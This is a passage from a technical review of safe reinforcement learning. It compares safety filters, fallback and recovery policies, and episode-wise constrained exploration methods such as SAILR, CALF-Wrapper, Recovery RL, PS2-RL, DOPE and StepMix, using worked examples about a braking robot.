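Take $\alpha=4$ per second and a speed of 4 m/s. With 6 m free, the learner may accelerate at up to 2 m/s². With 5 m free, it may hold its speed but not accelerate, and with 4.5 m it must brake at 1 m/s² or more. At 4 m, it must brake fully. The fallback's own action, $u=-2$, satisfies the condition whenever $h\ge 0$, so every state in the set has at least one permitted action.

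This method depends on the model even more than a yes-or-no simulation does, because it needs the model's derivatives as well as its predictions. Derivatives are unreliable where the motion changes suddenly, for example when a walking robot's foot hits the ground. The computer applies the condition only at control steps, so $\alpha$ has to be small enough that the margin can't reach zero between them.

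### Does filtering make the learner worse?

Oh and colleagues prove that a filter need not reduce the reward a learner can eventually achieve. They require the probability of ever entering a failure state to be exactly zero. Let $\Omega^*$ be the largest set of states in which some policy can keep the system safe forever. A perfect filter leaves an action alone if every possible next state lies in $\Omega^*$. Otherwise, it substitutes an action whose possible next states all lie in $\Omega^*$.

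The proof is easier to follow if the filter counts as part of the environment. Then no action causes a failure, so an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can train without a safety constraint. The best safe policy for the original problem also works there, because the filter never changes its actions. Filtering therefore can't lower the best achievable reward, and it can't raise that reward because any policy combined with the filter is itself a safe policy for the original problem. So an algorithm that converges on ordinary problems converges to the best safe behaviour here, provided training starts in $\Omega^*$ and the filter stays on after training.

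The experiments were consistent with this. In the goal task, both filtered learners did about as well as an unfiltered learner. In the circle task, the learner with the simulated check learned fastest and earned the most reward. Oh and colleagues suggest this is because driving fast near the wall otherwise leads to many unproductive crashes. They recommend training and deploying with the most permissive safety filter available.

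But a perfect filter needs much more than a reliable fallback, because it requires knowing which states the best possible policy could recover from. A filter that relies on the robot's brakes falls short because, like SOOPER with the same fallback, it keeps the learner out of states where only swerving would help. The theorem doesn't limit how much reward the learner loses with such a filter. Predicting more accurately what the brakes can do wouldn't help in this case, but a fallback that can steer would.

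### SAILR: comparing the learner with the fallback

Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, test something slightly different. Their algorithm, SAILR, compares the risk of the learner's action with the risk of the fallback's own action in the same state. Cost here measures the discounted probability of ever entering an unsafe state, and an agent that enters one can't leave it. Let $\bar Q(s,a)$ be an estimate of this cost if the agent takes action $a$ and the fallback acts from then on. The rule uses the difference, called the advantage:

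$$\bar A(s,a)=\bar Q(s,a)-\bar Q(s,\hat\pi).$$

The fallback takes over if the advantage exceeds a threshold $\eta$. For example, if the learner's action carries a 3.5% risk and the fallback's action a 3% risk, the advantage is $0.035 - 0.03 = 0.005$, so the learner proceeds when $\eta = 0.01$.

This matters most where the fallback is useless. At 4 m/s and 3 m from the obstacle, braking is certain to end in a collision. A rule that limits total risk would switch to braking anyway. SAILR's rule would let the learner try to swerve, since hardly any action can be much worse than a certain collision. For the same reason, it would block very little else there, so it would give the learner almost no protection.

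If the estimate is exact and $\eta=0$, the filtered learner's risk from the starting states is no higher than the fallback's own, because no step leaves the learner at higher risk than the fallback's step would have. The fallback doesn't have to be safe in any other state. This also avoids the problem with random outcomes in SOOPER's proof. After a lucky outcome, the learner can't go on to incur the cost it avoided, because it is now compared with a fallback that would incur no cost from there. However, unless engineers raise $\eta$, the learner can't use any of the allowed risk that the fallback would leave unused.

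In practice, the estimate is never exact. Wagener and colleagues therefore require that, for every safe state and every action,

$$\bar Q(s,a)+\sigma\ \ge\ c(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\bar Q(s',\hat\pi)\big].$$

The estimate for an action has to be at least as high as its immediate cost plus the estimated cost from the next state, apart from a small allowance $\sigma$. It may overstate the danger but must hardly ever understate it. The assumption about unvisited states is now an assumption about the estimate. The fallback may fail in those states, but the estimate has to account for nearly all of those failures.

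Their safety theorem limits the filtered learner's risk to

$$\bar Q(s_0,\hat\pi)+\frac{\sigma+\eta}{1-\gamma},$$

averaged over starting states $s_0$. (The extra term also has a maximum, which matters only when the bound is already useless.) With $\gamma=0.99$, the division multiplies $\sigma+\eta$ by 100. If the fallback's estimated risk is 1% and $\sigma+\eta=0.001$, the bound is 11%. A learned estimate is harder still to use. If it differs from an exact one by at most 0.001 in every state, $\sigma$ can be almost 0.002, which adds about 20 percentage points to the bound. This is a worst case in which every small error points the same way, but errors in unfamiliar states could easily do that.

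SAILR also trains the learner to manage without the filter. Whenever the fallback intervenes, the training episode ends with a penalty of 1, so the learner comes to avoid actions that trigger interventions. Engineers can then remove the filter, and the learner's risk stays within the same bound plus an allowance for imperfect training. Its reward falls short of the best policy's by at most $2/(1-\gamma)$ times the probability that the best policy would have triggered an intervention, plus a similar allowance. With $\gamma=0.99$ and a probability of 10%, the learner could lose up to 20 out of a maximum total reward of 100, before that allowance.

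The original experiments used two simulated robots. A point robot earned reward for moving quickly around a circle but had to stay in a region smaller than the circle. Its fallback slowed it to a stop. A running robot, the half-cheetah, earned reward for speed but had to keep one part of its body within a range of heights. Wagener and colleagues compared SAILR with three methods for constrained problems. On the point robot, SAILR earned more reward and caused fewer violations. On the half-cheetah, it had orders of magnitude fewer violations during training and performed about as well afterwards as CPO, an established method. Some tests also used a deliberately inaccurate model. In all the main experiments, the estimate included an added penalty for coming close to an unsafe state, which made interventions more cautious than the theory requires.

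On the half-cheetah, they also tried a simple rule that looked only at the predicted height after the next action. It prevented every violation during training, but the learner was consistently unsafe once they removed it. They think the rule probably blocked every action in some states. There, the learner gets the penalty whatever it does, so it has no safe alternative to learn. A longer simulation of the fallback avoided this problem. Having no violations during training with a filter therefore doesn't show that the learner is safe without it.

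Wendl and colleagues later compared SOOPER with other methods, including SAILR. SAILR did not earn more reward than SOOPER while staying within the cost budget on any of their five main tasks.

### CALF-Wrapper: switching without a model

Malaniya and colleagues propose CALF-Wrapper, a rule that needs much less computation, for a learner that has finished training. Many reinforcement learning algorithms train a critic, a network that estimates the future reward from each state. CALF-Wrapper stores the critic's value at the start of an episode. The learner acts whenever the value of the current state exceeds the stored value by at least a threshold $\nu$, and the new value then replaces the stored one. Otherwise the fallback usually acts, but at random steps the learner acts instead, with a probability that shrinks over time. Once the system is in the goal region, the fallback always acts.

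This rule limits how often the learner can act, but doesn't test whether the fallback would work. If the critic's value has an upper limit, it can rise by $\nu$ only a finite number of times, and the random steps also run out eventually. From then on the fallback acts alone. If the fallback would reach the goal from wherever the system is at that point, the combination reaches the goal too.

The finite number can be very large. For a critic that starts at $-100$ and can't exceed zero, the threshold of 0.0155 used on one test task would permit about 6,450 learner steps based on the critic. Episodes on that task lasted 200 steps.

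As stated, the theorems require the fallback to be able to reach the goal from every state, but their proofs require this from fewer states. The result about eventually reaching the goal needs it only from the states where the learner might hand over for the last time. A second theorem bounds how long reaching the goal takes and how far the system strays. Its proof applies the requirement to the starting state, the states just after a learner action, and states close to the goal, all within a bounded distance of the goal. But the fallback may never have visited the states just after a learner action. CALF-Wrapper narrows the original assumption to a bounded region but does not remove it. Engineers could instead train the fallback to reach the goal from these unvisited states.

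The size of the region depends on the critic. Under the second theorem, the learner may act only where the critic's value is at least as high as at the start, and the theorem assumes that these states lie within a bounded region. If the critic assigns high values to distant states missing from its training data, that region may be enormous. Malaniya and colleagues suggest lowering the critic's values outside an area that contains all the training states. By default, their program doesn't apply the theorem's restriction to the random steps.

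CALF-Wrapper was tested on four simulated tasks, with 100 episodes per setting. The table shows the average total reward for the paper's recommended setting, in which the random steps give the learner control of about 10% of the episode. Higher values are better, and "weak" and "strong" refer to learners from different stages of training.

| Task | Fallback alone | With weak learner | With strong learner | Fallback's share of actions with strong learner |
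|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swing a pendulum upright | −373 | −376 | −203 | 85% |
| Swing up a pole on a cart | −763 | −614 | −481 | 85% |
| Steer an underwater vehicle around a contaminated zone | −660 | −1,889 | −498 | 83% |
| Collect a moving treasure on the way to a goal | −30 | −116 | 33 | 56% |

Every combination in the table ended in the goal region in all 100 episodes. The strong learner alone did so in 77 episodes with the pendulum and 92 with the pole. When the learner was strong, the combination also earned more reward than the fallback alone on all four tasks. With the weak learner, the underwater vehicle reached its goal but collected almost three times the penalty the fallback would have collected alone.

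When the random steps were designed to give the strong learner at least 70% of the episode, the treasure-collecting robot was in the goal region at the end of only 6 episodes in 100. The theorem still held because it guarantees only eventual success, and the fallback might have reached the goal later. That guarantee may not be good enough for a robot with a limited battery.

Malaniya and colleagues also added random noise to the critic, up to 200 times the threshold. The system still reached the goal in every episode, although the reward fell substantially on two tasks. One would expect this if the fallback can reach the goal from almost anywhere in these simulations, since the critic's accuracy then matters mainly for the reward. Independent noise at each step is also a milder error than consistently overrating one unfamiliar region.

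The method needs no model of the environment and took less than 0.3 milliseconds per step on a graphics processor. But it hasn't run on a physical system, and Malaniya and colleagues say that it doesn't detect or prevent collisions or other constraint violations. If the braking robot's goal lies just beyond an obstacle, the critic's value may keep rising as the robot speeds towards the goal. The rule would then keep choosing the learner, even after the brakes could no longer stop the robot in time.

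## Training the fallback for the states it will meet

Predicting whether the fallback would work keeps the learner safe, but a weak fallback greatly restricts what the learner can do. Training can produce a stronger fallback if it covers the states where the learner will hand over control.

### Reset policies, recovery policies and cautious critics

Early work on this aimed partly to save labour, since a robot learning a task usually needs someone to put everything back after each attempt. In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) trained two policies that take turns. A forward policy attempts the task, then a reset policy tries to return to the starting conditions. The reset policy earns a high reward in states that resemble the start, such as standing upright for a walking robot. It begins wherever the forward policy stopped, so it practises in the states that the forward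 policy reaches.

The reset policy takes over when its estimate of its own future reward, $Q_{\text{reset}}(s,a)$, falls below a threshold for the forward policy's proposed action. If a successful reset earns 1 and anything else earns 0, $Q_{\text{reset}}$ estimates the probability that a reset would succeed, so a threshold of 0.4 blocks every action that leaves less than an estimated 40% chance. As the reset policy improves, more actions pass and the forward policy can go further from the start. A person steps in only after the reset policy has failed a set number of times in a row.

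On a simulated task of pushing a puck to a goal, this method eventually earned the same reward as training with a manual reset after every episode, and it needed half as many manual resets. With a simulated cheetah running on a cliff, it needed about a tenth as many and ended with a higher reward. The method's estimates can be wrong in unfamiliar states, so Eysenbach and colleagues trained 20 networks to make them. With a single network, the puck-pushing agent failed to learn and still needed many manual resets.

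Safety often doesn't require returning all the way to the start. In *Recovery RL*, Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) trained a recovery policy that only has to reach a nearby low-risk state. They first collected examples of failure. For navigation tasks, they placed the agent at random points and drove it into the nearest obstacle. For a task in which a simulated arm had to lift one block without toppling the others, they guided the arm towards the block and added noise to its movements once it was close. This produced 20,000 transitions, 363 of which contained a violation.

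The program uses these data to train a risk critic, a network that estimates the discounted probability of a future violation:

$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s_t,a_t)=c_t+(1-c_t)\,\gamma_{\text{risk}}\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q_{\text{risk}}(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\big].$$

Here $c_t$ is 1 if the state violates the constraint and 0 otherwise. The recovery policy learns to choose actions with a low estimated risk, and it takes over whenever the learner's proposed action exceeds a risk threshold. Both networks keep training as new data arrive. The critic estimates the risk when the learner and the recovery policy continue to share control. Unlike the estimates in SOOPER and SAILR, its estimate doesn't directly predict what would happen if the recovery policy took over permanently.

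Thananjeyan and colleagues compared methods by the ratio of successes to violations during training. In simulation, their method's ratio was 2 to 20 times higher than the next best method's. It was 3 times higher on a surgical robot that had to reach a target without touching obstacles, using only camera images, but they ran each method just three times on the robot. In the block-lifting task, leaving out the initial failure data did much more harm than switching off the later updates.

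Thananjeyan and colleagues also checked whether the recovery policy was already in control when violations happened. In block lifting, it was in control for 95% of violations in one version of the method and 98% in the other. They find this encouraging because the signal that triggers the recovery policy could also be used to call a human supervisor. But in these cases the recovery policy failed to prevent the violation even though the critic had detected the danger, so the result is less reassuring for anyone relying on that policy.

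Late handovers may explain part of this. A violation that is certain to happen in $k$ steps has a risk of $\gamma_{\text{risk}}^k$. One version used a discount of 0.75 and a threshold of 0.25, so a certain violation five steps away had a risk of 0.24 and did not trigger a handover. Even with a perfect critic, the recovery policy would have had at most four steps to prevent the violation. The other version's settings allowed up to six. On the surgical robot, the problem was instead that the critic missed the danger, so the recovery policy was never in control when a violation occurred.

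*Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) uses no separate fallback. The agent receives only a signal of whether it has failed, and trains a critic to overestimate the probability of failure. Training pushes the estimate up for actions the current policy would choose and down for actions already in the data, so untried actions look riskier. Before each step, the agent draws an action from its own policy and redraws up to 100 times until the estimated risk is below a threshold. If no action passes, it takes the one with the lowest estimated risk.

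On five simulated tasks, this reduced failure rates by up to 50% compared with earlier methods. But redrawing helps only if the policy sometimes proposes a safe action. If each draw from the braking robot's learner now has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being hard braking, the chance of getting it in 100 draws is less than 10%. A separate recovery policy doesn't have this problem, because training for reward doesn't teach it to stop braking.

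### Getting data from dangerous states

All three methods need experience of danger. Eysenbach and colleagues concede that their agent can't learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has visited that state or a similar one and needed a manual reset. Bharadhwaj and colleagues still saw quite a few failures early in training, even when they set the permitted probability of failure to zero. Thananjeyan and colleagues avoided many uncontrolled failures by causing controlled ones, which is reasonable when the failure is a toppled block but isn't an option for learning what to do after hitting a pedestrian.

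Data from near misses are easier to collect. For *SEVI* (2026), operators used remote control to steer a robot back to safety from states close to failure. They recorded 150 recoveries for each simulated task and 200 on hardware. Recovering takes a narrower set of actions than completing a whole task, so fewer demonstrations are enough. The recovery policy then learns to lower the estimated risk while staying close to what the operators did, which discourages it from taking actions the data don't cover. However, the operators have to know which states are dangerous, and before its accident Cruise probably wouldn't have thought to record a recovery with a person lying under the bumper.

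In a simulator, crashes cost nothing, but the simulator may be wrong. A common remedy is domain randomisation, which trains one policy across many variants of the simulator with, for example, different friction or motor strength. As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, explain why the result can still be unsafe. Averaging over the variants can hide the bad ones, and the real robot may not match any of them. They therefore charge the policy extra wherever the variants disagree about what happens next:

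$$\tilde c(s,a)=c(s,a)+\lambda\sum_j \operatorname{Var}\big(s'_{1,j},\dots,s'_{n,j}\big),$$

where $s'_{i,j}$ is variant $i$'s prediction for state variable $j$ at the next step. If $\lambda$ is large enough and the real world is close enough to the simulated variants, a policy that meets the budget with this higher cost also meets it in reality. Policies trained this way satisfied their constraints on two real robots without any training in the real world. The penalty can't account for something that every variant leaves out, though. If all the simulated floors are dry, the variants may agree closely about braking and all be wrong about a wet one.

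The guarantee also covers only the starting states used in training. As and colleagues trained policies to perform tasks, so the usual starting states were appropriate, but they may not be for a fallback. A policy that cruises at 1 m/s could meet the budget in every variant without learning to stop from 4 m/s. SOOPER's pessimistically trained fallbacks have the same problem. To prepare a fallback for handovers, engineers would have to start many simulated episodes in dangerous states, such as at high speed close to an obstacle.

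Prashant and Easwaran generate those starting states automatically. After a first phase of training, their program draws two boundaries, one strict and one lenient, around the states from which the policy seems safe. The states between the boundaries are "tentatively unsafe", and a second phase trains the policy from there. A variational autoencoder, a network that learns to produce new examples resembling its training data, generates these states. Prashant and Easwaran report that this tightened their bounds on the risk considerably more than adding random disturbances or random actions did. But the autoencoder learns from states the policy has already encountered, so it is more likely to produce variations on known dangers than new kinds of danger.

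*Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) describes a way to train a policy on dangerous states without running any agents in them. The method generates states in which agents are moving towards nearby walls, obstacles or each other, and trains the policy to imitate the actions an existing safety filter would choose there. In the paper, this policy is the learner, which should eventually work without the filter, but a fallback could be trained in the same way.

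Because no agent moves during these queries, none can crash, but the program also can't test whether the filter's action would have worked. In Ross and Bagnell's cliff example, the expert's advice was still easy to imitate after the car had left the road. A policy trained on invented states is therefore only as good as its teacher in those states, which the teacher may never have visited either.

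### Keeping up with a changing learner

A fallback can become poorly prepared as the learner changes. For example, it may have practised stopping from 3 m/s before the learner discovers that 4 m/s earns more reward. The learner faces a similar problem, because the effect of the actions it proposes depends on a fallback that is also changing. Thananjeyan and colleagues acknowledge that such shifting environments are still difficult to analyse theoretically. Their informal argument that the learner will improve assumes that the recovery mechanism stays fixed after the initial training.

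One response is to keep training the fallback on a broad mix of data. *FAITH* (2026) retains unsafe and near-boundary experience from earlier learners so that the networks don't forget dangers that the current learner avoids. It also runs the fallback occasionally, which gives the critic data on what the fallback does. This should prevent forgetting, but it can't supply experience of a speed that no learner has reached yet.

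Another response is to make the learner change slowly. Bharadhwaj and colleagues limit the KL divergence between successive policies to $\delta$, and prove a bound on the new policy's probability of failure. The bound includes the term

$$\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\epsilon_C$ is the largest average change in risk, in any state, from taking one action of the new policy instead of following the old one. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\delta=0.01$, this comes to about $1{,}400\,\epsilon_C$. A change in risk of 0.0007 is then enough to bring the term to 1, where it no longer limits a probability. The critic's deliberate overestimation offsets some of this, but without a large offset the theorem says little unless the updates are tiny. Small updates may still help in practice, since they give the critic time to learn about new states before the learner goes much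 further.

It may be simpler to train the fallback first and then keep it fixed. *Turning Safety into Competence*, a 2026 paper on robots that compete in games, pairs each task policy with a fixed filter and fallback, and uses the same filter and fallback in training and deployment. The task policy then adapts to the fallback and learns to avoid actions that would trigger an override. The fallback doesn't have to adapt to the task policy, provided that the filter keeps the task policy in states the fallback can handle. This is hard to guarantee when the filter is itself a learned network. For example, the theoretical result in *FAITH* applies to an ideal filter that the trained one only approximates.

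### Ending the regress in a certified set

A learned fallback is another neural network that may fail in unfamiliar states. Adding a second fallback only helps if that one is reliable, and if engineers train it too, it may fail in the same way. The last fallback therefore has to be something that doesn't depend on training.

Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, end it with a small region that they can analyse by hand. Their method, PS2-RL, divides the backup policy into two parts:

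$$\pi_b(s)=\begin{cases}\pi_{\mathcal B}(s) & \text{if } s\in\mathcal B,\\ \pi_{\text{SA}}(s) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The base set $\mathcal B$ is a small neighbourhood of a steady condition, such as a drone hovering in place. Once the system is in this set, a simple linear controller $\pi_{\mathcal B}$ keeps it there, and one can prove this with standard control theory. A learned safe-arrival policy $\pi_{\text{SA}}$ tries to bring the system into the set from outside. For the braking robot, the safe-arrival policy would stop the robot, and the base controller would then hold the brakes.

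Only the base set and its controller need a proof. The filter is a backup control barrier function, so it confines the learner to usable states, from which the simulated backup safely reaches $\mathcal B$ within a fixed time $T$. If the safe-arrival policy has learned to accelerate when moving at 4 m/s and the simulation ends in a collision, the state isn't usable and the filter keeps the learner out of it. Bad training shrinks the usable region but can't add an unsafe state to it. This holds whatever actions the network outputs along the simulated path, provided the simulation is accurate.

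Training makes the region larger. The safe-arrival policy receives a reward of 1 when it first reaches $\mathcal B$ safely, discounted by $\beta$ for each step, so a safe arrival after $N$ steps is worth $\beta^N$. A path that breaks the constraint or never arrives is worth zero. With $\beta=0.99$, arriving after 20 steps is worth 0.82 and after 40 steps 0.67. Faster arrival enlarges the region because the policy must reach $\mathcal B$ within the time limit $T$. If $T$ is 2 s, a policy that brakes at 1 m/s² can stop in time only from 2 m/s or less, while one that brakes at 2 m/s² can do so from 4 m/s. A longer limit would also enlarge the region, but the filter would have more conditions to check at every step.

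Once the safe-arrival policy is ready, Yun and colleagues freeze it and train the learner. The filter becomes a final, differentiable layer of the learner's network, so training can account for how a change in the learner's proposed action would affect the action the robot takes.

They tested the method on two simulated tasks. In one, a vehicle had to follow a winding path that left its lane. In the other, a quadrotor had to fly a vertical loop that went above a ceiling. Both had to follow their paths less accurately to stay safe. The table compares a hand-designed safe-arrival policy with the learned one.

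| Measure | Hand-designed | Learned |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle: size of the usable region | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Vehicle: sideways error | 0.97 m | 0.53 m |
| Vehicle: speed error | 0.43 m/s | 0.80 m/s |
| Quadrotor: task-relevant states it can recover from | 60% | 84% |
| Quadrotor: the same, near the ceiling | 35.5% | 69.3% |
| Quadrotor: position error | 1.34 m | 0.59 m |

Both versions stayed safe in all 10,000 test episodes on each task, so the learned policy's advantage was that it let the learner do more. (The vehicle's larger speed error came from a reward that gave more weight to its sideways position.) Two standard methods for constrained problems were safe in only 30% and 64% of episodes with the vehicle, and 59% and 70% with the quadrotor.

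When Yun and colleagues removed the final layer from the trained quadrotor policy, none of its episodes were safe, because the learner had come to depend completely on the layer's correction. Adding the layer only after training kept every episode safe, but the tracking errors were 41–45% larger than with the layer in place throughout. Training the quadrotor's safe-arrival policy took 40 minutes on one graphics processor, while training the learner took almost 13 hours.

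These experiments directly measure how a learned fallback performs in the kinds of states where it would take over. For the vehicle, Yun and colleagues checked a grid of almost 5 million states. In a separate test with a longer time limit, they examined one cross-section, where the usable region covered 98% of the largest region any policy could keep safe. But the training states came from the same region as the test grid, so the results show how well the policy handles states between those it trained on, not states outside that region. According to *SAFTER* (2026), an earlier method called RLBUS also trained a neural backup policy to enlarge the recoverable region.

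PS2-RL can work with a poor safe-arrival policy, but it needs an accurate model. Its guarantee requires known, deterministic dynamics, and Yun and colleagues haven't tested the method on hardware. They suggest that a differentiable simulator could replace the hand-written equations, but the simulator would also have to be accurate.

The method also needs a condition that the system can safely stay in. A small robot in an empty hall can safely stand still, and a drone can hover until its battery runs low. A robotaxi in a live lane has no such condition immediately available. Engineers would first have to find a place where the car can safely wait, and the safe-arrival policy would have to be able to get the car there using whatever sensors still work.

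## Limiting when and where the fallback is queried

Training a fallback for dangerous states requires either data from those states or an accurate simulator. Engineers can instead leave the fallback as it is and use it only in states where it has already worked. Several methods do this, and each requires a weaker assumption than that the fallback works everywhere. However, the learner improves more slowly or can't learn certain behaviour.

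### Using the fallback for whole episodes

The simplest restriction is never to switch policies during an episode. Either the fallback or a new policy controls the whole episode, beginning in a usual starting state. Engineers then need to know only the fallback's expected cost from those starting states, which they can measure by running it.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints*, describe an algorithm called EpsMix that chooses between the two policies at random before each episode. Their constraint is a minimum expected reward, but the same idea works with a cost budget. Suppose the budget is 25 and the fallback's expected cost is 5. The data so far show only that the new policy's expected cost is at most 65. If the new policy runs with probability $p$, the constraint is

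$$65p+5(1-p)\le 25,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p\le\frac{20}{60}=\frac13.$$

The new policy may therefore run in at most one third of episodes. More data should lower the upper bound. If the bound falls to 45, the new policy may run in half of episodes, and if it falls to 25, in all of them.

This keeps the average within the budget, but not every episode. In 30 episodes, the new policy might run 10 times at a cost of 65 and the fallback 20 times at a cost of 5. The total is 750, or 25 per episode, but 10 episodes go far over the budget. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the policy EpsMix picks for a particular episode may miss the required level.

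Some earlier methods are looser still because they constrain the total cost over all episodes. After 100 fallback episodes with a cost of 5 each, the agent would be 2,000 units under the limit and could in principle incur a cost of 2,025 in a single episode.

Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021), in *DOPE*, require each policy to meet the budget in expectation on its own, without help from cheaper episodes. Their algorithm works in environments with a finite list of states and actions. It assumes that the fallback's expected cost from the starting state is known and below the budget. The fallback controls the first $K_o$ episodes. From then on, DOPE chooses a policy before each episode and runs it to the end, using an inflated cost to decide which policies are acceptable:

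$$\bar c(s,a)=\hat c(s,a)+\beta^{l}(s,a)+H\,\bar\beta^{p}(s,a).$$

Here $\hat c$ is the average cost observed so far, $\beta^l$ is a margin for error in that average, $\bar\beta^p$ is a margin for error in the estimated transition probabilities, and $H$ is the length of an episode. Both margins shrink as the agent collects data on an action, so the formula assigns a high cost to unfamiliar actions. But an action adds to a policy's expected cost only in proportion to how often the policy takes it, so DOPE can try unfamiliar actions as long as it does so rarely.

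At first the margins are so wide that even the fallback may fail the test. Running the fallback narrows them along its own paths. Once it passes, at least one acceptable policy always exists, and the gap between its cost and the budget leaves room for exploration. Bura and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every policy DOPE runs meets the budget. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, they set the length of the initial phase to

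$$K_o\approx\frac{S^2AH^4}{(d-d_b)^2},$$

where $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions and $d_b$ is the fallback's expected cost. For the braking robot with 10,000 grid points, three actions, 100 steps per episode and a gap of 20, this comes to $7.5\times10^{13}$ episodes. With a fallback that costs 23 instead of 5, the gap is only 2 and the phase is 100 times longer.

One experiment with DOPE simulated a wireless base station that streams media to a device. The station had to keep the device's buffer from running empty while using its fast service in at most five of ten steps on average. The fallback used a fifth of that budget. Even for this small problem, with 21 buffer levels and two actions, the formula gives about 550,000 episodes. In 20 runs, DOPE's policies never exceeded the budget in expectation, while a method without safety during learning exceeded it significantly.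 An earlier safe method, OptPessLP, had not explored enough by the end and was still losing reward at a steady rate. Less cautious fallbacks reduced DOPE's total loss somewhat, probably because the agent gives up less reward during the initial phase.

### Letting the fallback start the episode

Li and colleagues also propose StepMix, in which the fallback controls the first $h$ steps of an episode and the new policy controls the rest. Because the fallback acts first, it meets only states it would reach on its own. Safety requires only that the fallback earn more than the required minimum from the starting state.

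Before each episode, StepMix calculates a lower bound on the expected reward for every possible $h$. It then picks the smallest $h$ whose bound meets the minimum and randomises which policy takes one of the steps to remove any excess over the minimum. Suppose an episode has three steps and the minimum is 2.2. The bound is 2.3 if the fallback takes the first two steps, but 2.1 if it takes only the first. StepMix then gives the first step to the fallback, the third to the new policy, and the second to either with equal probability, which makes the bound exactly 2.2.

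No policy takes over from the learner, so the learner's part of the episode needs its own safety argument. StepMix uses a lower bound on the whole episode's reward. Where an action has very little data, the bound counts all later reward as zero, the worst possible outcome when rewards lie between 0 and 1. StepMix has to predict how the learner will cope in states the fallback has reached and in every state after that, whereas SOOPER has to predict how the fallback would cope in states the learner has reached. The braking robot's fallback might drive the first half of a corridor at 1 m/s, after which the learner speeds up to 4 m/s with nothing to stop it if the prediction was wrong.

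A minimum reward also doesn't necessarily limit harm. Li and colleagues suggest that a guarantee for each episode could ensure that a robot suffers no damage while it learns to walk, but this works only if damage reduces the reward enough. If a collision subtracts one unit of reward and faster driving adds two, a policy that always collides can still meet the minimum.

StepMix loses little reward in the long run. Over $K$ episodes, its regret bound grows like $\sqrt{H^3SAK}$, the best possible rate even without a constraint, plus an amount that doesn't grow with $K$ except through logarithmic factors. DOPE's bound is

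$$\tilde{\mathcal O}\Big(\frac{SH^3}{d-d_b}\sqrt{AK}\Big),$$

so halving the gap between the budget and the fallback's cost doubles the bound, however long training lasts. StepMix has an easier problem, though. The best policy earns at least as much as the fallback, which is already above the minimum, so the constraint eventually stops mattering. In a CMDP, the best policy may use the whole cost budget, and then any remaining margin for error keeps reducing the reward.

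The experiments used tiny, randomly generated environments. In those with five states, five actions and three steps, StepMix and EpsMix reached the optimal policy without violations in any setting, and EpsMix was slightly faster. An unconstrained method broke the constraint in early episodes. In a comparison with four states and two actions, DOPE was the first to depart from the fallback but had much higher regret than StepMix and EpsMix, and OptPess-LP never departed from it. Li and colleagues also replaced the given fallback with one learned from 5,000 or 8,000 recorded episodes, which made little difference. A policy learned from recordings may be unreliable in states missing from those recordings, but StepMix uses it only from the starting state.

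*Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses the same order to speed up learning. A guide policy controls the first part of each episode and an exploration policy controls the rest. The guide's part shrinks in stages. Suppose a task gives a reward only after 20 correct choices in a row, each between two actions. An agent that chooses at random succeeds about once in a million episodes. If the guide makes the first 18 choices, the agent succeeds one time in four and can learn the last two choices quickly. The guide then makes 17 choices, and so on.

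The method's theory assumes the guide visits the states the optimal policy visits, at least when suitable features describe them. The guide doesn't have to take the best actions there. A guide that cruises at 1 m/s would probably not meet this condition if the optimal policy drives at 4 m/s. In that case the fallback would never face an unfamiliar state, but the learner would get little help with the states it most needs to learn about.

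*Rocket Landing Control with Random Annealing Jump Start Reinforcement Learning* (2024) randomly chooses how long the guide policy acts in each episode, and lowers the maximum once performance passes a threshold. After the guide stops, the exploration policy acts until the episode ends, and the algorithm doesn't check its actions. This is fine in a simulator, but a real rocket would also need something like StepMix's bound.

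### Learning only from safe behaviour

Engineers can also keep the learner out of the environment until training is over. In *Safe-Support Q-Learning*, Lim, Jeong and Lee (2026) collect all the training data with a trusted behaviour policy. This policy can be a hand-written controller with some randomness added, or one trained to imitate safe recordings, in which case the learner trains on the recordings alone. The method assumes that the behaviour policy stays within the safe set and varies its actions enough to reveal better ones, but the policy doesn't have to be close to optimal.

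The learner never sees an accident, so its value estimates contain no direct evidence of which actions are dangerous. Ordinary Q-learning makes this worse, because it assumes that the agent will take whichever next action has the highest estimated value, even if the data don't contain that action. Lim and colleagues therefore penalise KL divergence from the behaviour policy. The learned policy becomes

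$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\tilde\pi_b(a\mid s)\,e^{Q(s,a)/\lambda}}{\sum_{a'}\tilde\pi_b(a'\mid s)\,e^{Q(s,a')/\lambda}},$$

where $Q$ is the estimated value of an action, $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty, and $\tilde\pi_b$ is a slightly smoothed version of the behaviour policy. SPIBB also stays near a trusted policy, but it decides how far to depart by counting data.

Suppose the behaviour policy brakes with probability 50%, holds its speed with probability 49% and accelerates with probability 1%. If the estimated values of these actions are 2, 3 and 5 respectively, the learned policy accelerates about 10% of the time with $\lambda=1$ and about 49% of the time with $\lambda=0.5$. The smaller penalty allows more improvement but gives much less protection if the value of accelerating is overestimated.

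If the behaviour policy has exactly zero probability of ever leaving the safe set, a learner that uses only its actions can't leave the set either, because the behaviour policy could also have reached every state the learner reaches. But this argument fails if the probability is merely very small. Suppose the behaviour policy accelerates by 0.2 m/s with probability 10% at each step. Going from 1 m/s to 4 m/s takes 15 such steps in a row, which has a probability of $10^{-15}$, so 4 m/s almost certainly won't appear in the data. A learned policy that favours acceleration could reach it within two seconds.

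The smoothing creates a smaller problem of the same kind, because it gives every action some probability, including those the behaviour policy never takes. Lim and colleagues point out that this doesn't affect safety during training, when only the original behaviour policy acts. But the formula for the learned policy uses the smoothed version. If smoothing gives a dangerous action a 1% probability at each step and all the estimated values are equal, the learned policy has a 63% chance of taking it at least once in 100 steps.

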